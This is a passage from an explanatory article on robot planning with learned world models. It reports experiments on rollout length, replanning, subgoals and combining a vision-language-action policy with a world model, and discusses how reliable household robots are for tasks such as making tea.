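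With five-step rollouts, three of the encoders gave a reliable ranking for targets up to five steps away, and V-JEPA 2.1 and one other did so for targets up to ten steps away. The expert typically needed about 33 steps to finish a task, with a range of 16 to 53. The table shows the percentage of random sequences that beat the expert's sequence, using V-JEPA 2.1 on four tasks with doors and drawers, where guessing would give 50%.

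| Steps imagined | Target 5 steps away | Target 10 steps away | Target 20 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 5.2 | 32.9 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 15.7 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The ranking was almost perfect whenever the rollout was long enough to reach the target, but the alternatives were random movements, which are easy to beat. When the alternatives were altered versions of the expert's own actions, between 2 and 25 per cent of them ranked above the expert's at twenty steps, depending on how small the alterations were.

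Training the predictor on its own five-step rollouts, instead of on single steps, extended its reliable range from five steps to ten. Training on rollouts of up to twenty steps extended it no further. A predictor 81 times larger, also trained on five-step rollouts, was more accurate but still reliable only up to ten steps.

Alrasheed and colleagues then replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, so that every prediction was exact. The planner still predicted only five steps ahead, and scored each plan by the true positions of the hand and the objects. It succeeded in 92 per cent of episodes when the target was five steps away, and in 41 per cent when it was twenty steps away. With the learned model, the planner succeeded in 40 per cent of episodes at twenty steps. A planner can therefore fail to reach a distant goal even if its model makes no mistakes.

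### Why closeness is a poor guide to progress

The score is reliable only if a good plan brings the robot closer to the target within the rollout. Suppose a gripper is above a worktop, with the kettle 20 centimetres to its right and the kettle's base 40 centimetres to its left. The target image shows the gripper holding the kettle on the base, and the arm moves 4 centimetres per step.

At the start, the gripper is 40 centimetres from where it should end up and the kettle is 60, so the combined distance from the target, measured as in the simulator test, is √(40² + 60²) ≈ 72 centimetres. If the gripper moves left for five steps without the kettle, the combined distance falls to √(20² + 60²) ≈ 63. If it moves right to fetch the kettle, the distance rises to √(60² + 60²) ≈ 85. A planner that plans five steps ahead therefore moves the gripper left. Observing the result and planning again doesn't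 help. The gripper continues to the base and stays there without the kettle, because any short movement away would increase the combined distance.

A twenty-step rollout solves the problem. If closing the gripper takes no time, the robot can reach the kettle in five steps and carry it to the base in another fifteen, which brings the distance to zero. It also helps to give the robot a nearer target first, such as an image of the gripper around the kettle, which it can match by moving five steps to the right.

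Detours like this are only part of the explanation, since the latent distance to the target fell almost steadily during the expert's runs. A more general problem is that all the candidate sequences look about equally good when the target is far away, which gives the planner little basis for choosing between them. For V-JEPA 2.1, the best random sequence came 40 per cent closer than the average one when the target was five steps away, but only 7 per cent closer when it was twenty steps away.

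A score that estimates progress instead of closeness could make short rollouts useful. MuZero uses its value estimate this way to score positions that the search has not played out to the end. But such a score has to be learned. Alrasheed and colleagues trained networks on demonstrations to score progress towards a goal, and these networks did no better than the simple distance. They did not test models like MuZero, which learn the latent state and the value together.

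### Feedback, longer rollouts and subgoals

Completing a task is harder than ranking an expert's moves, because the robot has to choose every move itself and continue from the result. Alrasheed and colleagues therefore let the V-JEPA 2.1 planner control the simulated arm on sixteen tasks, with twenty attempts at each.

| Method | Steps imagined | Target | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure imagination | 5 | Image of the finished task | 23% |
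| Pure imagination, longer rollout | 30 | Image of the finished task | 36% |
| Replanning after every step | 5 | Image of the finished task | 30% |
| Replanning, longer rollout, same computation | 30 | Image of the finished task | 47% |
| Replanning, longer rollout, six times the computation | 30 | Image of the finished task | 52% |
| Replanning with nearby subgoals | 5 | Expert's state five steps ahead | 76% |

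In pure imagination, the robot receives only the first image and then plans from its own predictions. Replanning with fresh observations raised success by only seven percentage points with five-step rollouts, but by sixteen with thirty-step rollouts. Fresh observations correct the robot's estimate of where things are, but this helps little if the score favours the wrong actions. Brooks's advice to sense often enough is therefore incomplete for this kind of planner.

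Longer rollouts take more computation, so with the same amount of computation per plan, the planner could consider only 17 candidates at a time instead of 100. It still succeeded more often with the longer rollouts. Accurate prediction also matters more once the rollout reaches the target. On eight tasks with targets twenty steps away, twenty-step rollouts raised the learned model's success rate from 17 to 37 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for the exact simulator. The two planners used different scores, so prediction errors may account for only part of the gap.

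Nearby subgoals helped most, but a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen wouldn't have them. They came from an expert that had already completed the same task with the objects in the same places. To make tea, the robot would need pictures of that kitchen at every stage of a successful attempt. Even the image of the finished task came from such a run. When that image showed the objects in different starting positions, replanning succeeded in 25 per cent of attempts with five-step rollouts and 32 per cent with thirty-step rollouts.

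The subgoals did not solve the tasks by themselves. In an earlier test on four tasks, a planner with the same kind of subgoals but an untrained predictor succeeded in only 0.8 per cent of attempts. With good subgoals, the trained model succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on four tasks similar to its training tasks, even when it received a new image only every ten steps. It failed when it received one only every 25 steps.

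A robot could generate its own subgoals with a second, coarser model. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez compare this to driving, where a person chooses a route first and then only has to think about reaching the next intersection. A tea robot could plan with facts such as "the kettle is full", as ExoPredicator does, and leave the movements between subgoals to a short-range model. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez warn that handling objects doesn't divide up as neatly as driving. A coarse plan that ignores the kettle's size might include a subgoal that the arm can't reach, or one that blocks the cupboard.

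### Checking a policy's proposals

Vision-language-action models learn to reproduce recorded robot movements from the accompanying images and instructions, so they don't have to search for a plan. Alrasheed and colleagues further trained π₀, one such model, on 939 simulated runs. It received a camera image, a written instruction, and the positions of the gripper and the object, and returned the robot's next fifty movements. It generates these movements from random noise, so it can propose different ones for the same situation.

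A model like π₀ proposes movements that suit the task but doesn't check what they will lead to. A world model can predict the results, but on its own it has to search through hundreds of candidate movements, most of them useless. Alrasheed and colleagues combined the two. At each step, π₀ proposed eight sequences of movements, the world model predicted five steps of each, and the robot began the sequence predicted to come closest to a subgoal five steps ahead.

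This raised average success on the sixteen tasks from 65 to 77 per cent, and no task got worse. Successes in 20 attempts rose from 10 to 19 for turning a dial and from 5 to 15 for an assembly task, but stayed at zero for pulling a handle. On seven tasks with room for improvement, checking the proposals with the learned model gave 82 per cent of the gain from checking them with the exact simulator.

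Choosing among proposals helps only if at least one of them is good. If each of eight proposals has an independent 20 per cent chance of being good, the chance that at least one is good is 83 per cent. If each has a 1 per cent chance, that falls to 8 per cent. The results show the same limit. Selection raised success from 25 to 49 per cent on four close variants of the training tasks, but only from 2.5 to 6 per cent on four tasks with new objects or movements.

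The comparison favoured the combined system, which received the expert's subgoals while π₀ alone did not. The learned predictions still mattered, since an untrained world model with the same subgoals did worse than π₀ alone. But the ordinary planner, with the same kind of subgoals and no help from π₀, had already succeeded in 76 per cent of attempts on the sixteen tasks and 99 per cent on the close variants. With subgoals available, adding π₀ mainly reduced the number of candidates the world model had to check, by a wide margin. The experiment doesn't show how well the combination would work without the expert's subgoals.

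### From simulated tasks to unfamiliar kitchens

These success rates can't be carried over to a real kitchen. The simulator gave π₀ the object's exact position, which a household robot would have to estimate from its sensors. Alrasheed and colleagues also checked their ranking test against 2,958 recordings of a real robot arm, but they didn't control the arm. Their own predictors ranked the recorded movements reliably for at most five frames, or one second. The recordings differed from the training data of V-JEPA 2-AC, the robot version of V-JEPA 2, as an unfamiliar kitchen would. That model favoured the recorded movements one frame ahead but did little better than chance ten frames ahead.

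This independent test is less encouraging than the developers' trials, in which V-JEPA 2-AC picked up and placed objects in two new laboratories. The results are compatible because the developers supplied a series of goal images and the arm replanned after every movement.

Vision-language-action models have made more progress in people's homes. In April 2025 Physical Intelligence reported that π₀.₅, a successor to its π₀ model, could clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. That data included about 400 hours of mobile robots doing household tasks in about 100 homes. The model first produces its own short subgoal in words, such as picking up a plate, and then the movements for it. The company scored attempts by how much of the task the robot completed, so a high average can include many unfinished tasks. A missed step is also easier to fix when tidying than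 when making tea, because a plate left on the counter can go into the sink later.

A video of a robot cleaning a kitchen shows that the robot has succeeded once. To estimate how often it succeeds, a reader needs to know the number of attempts, what counted as success, whether a person stepped in, and whether the robot had seen the kitchen before. Even ten successes in ten attempts are weak evidence of reliability, since a robot with a true success rate of 74 per cent would manage this about one time in twenty.

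Making tea also requires many successes in a row. Land and colleagues counted 40 to 50 separate acts. If a robot performed each of 45 acts correctly 98 per cent of the time, and one failure ruined the tea, it would finish only 40 per cent of the time. If it noticed every failure and could retry each failed act once, with the same chance of success, it would finish 98 per cent of the time. Looking often therefore helps a great deal, but only after mistakes that the robot can undo, such as dropping a tea bag.
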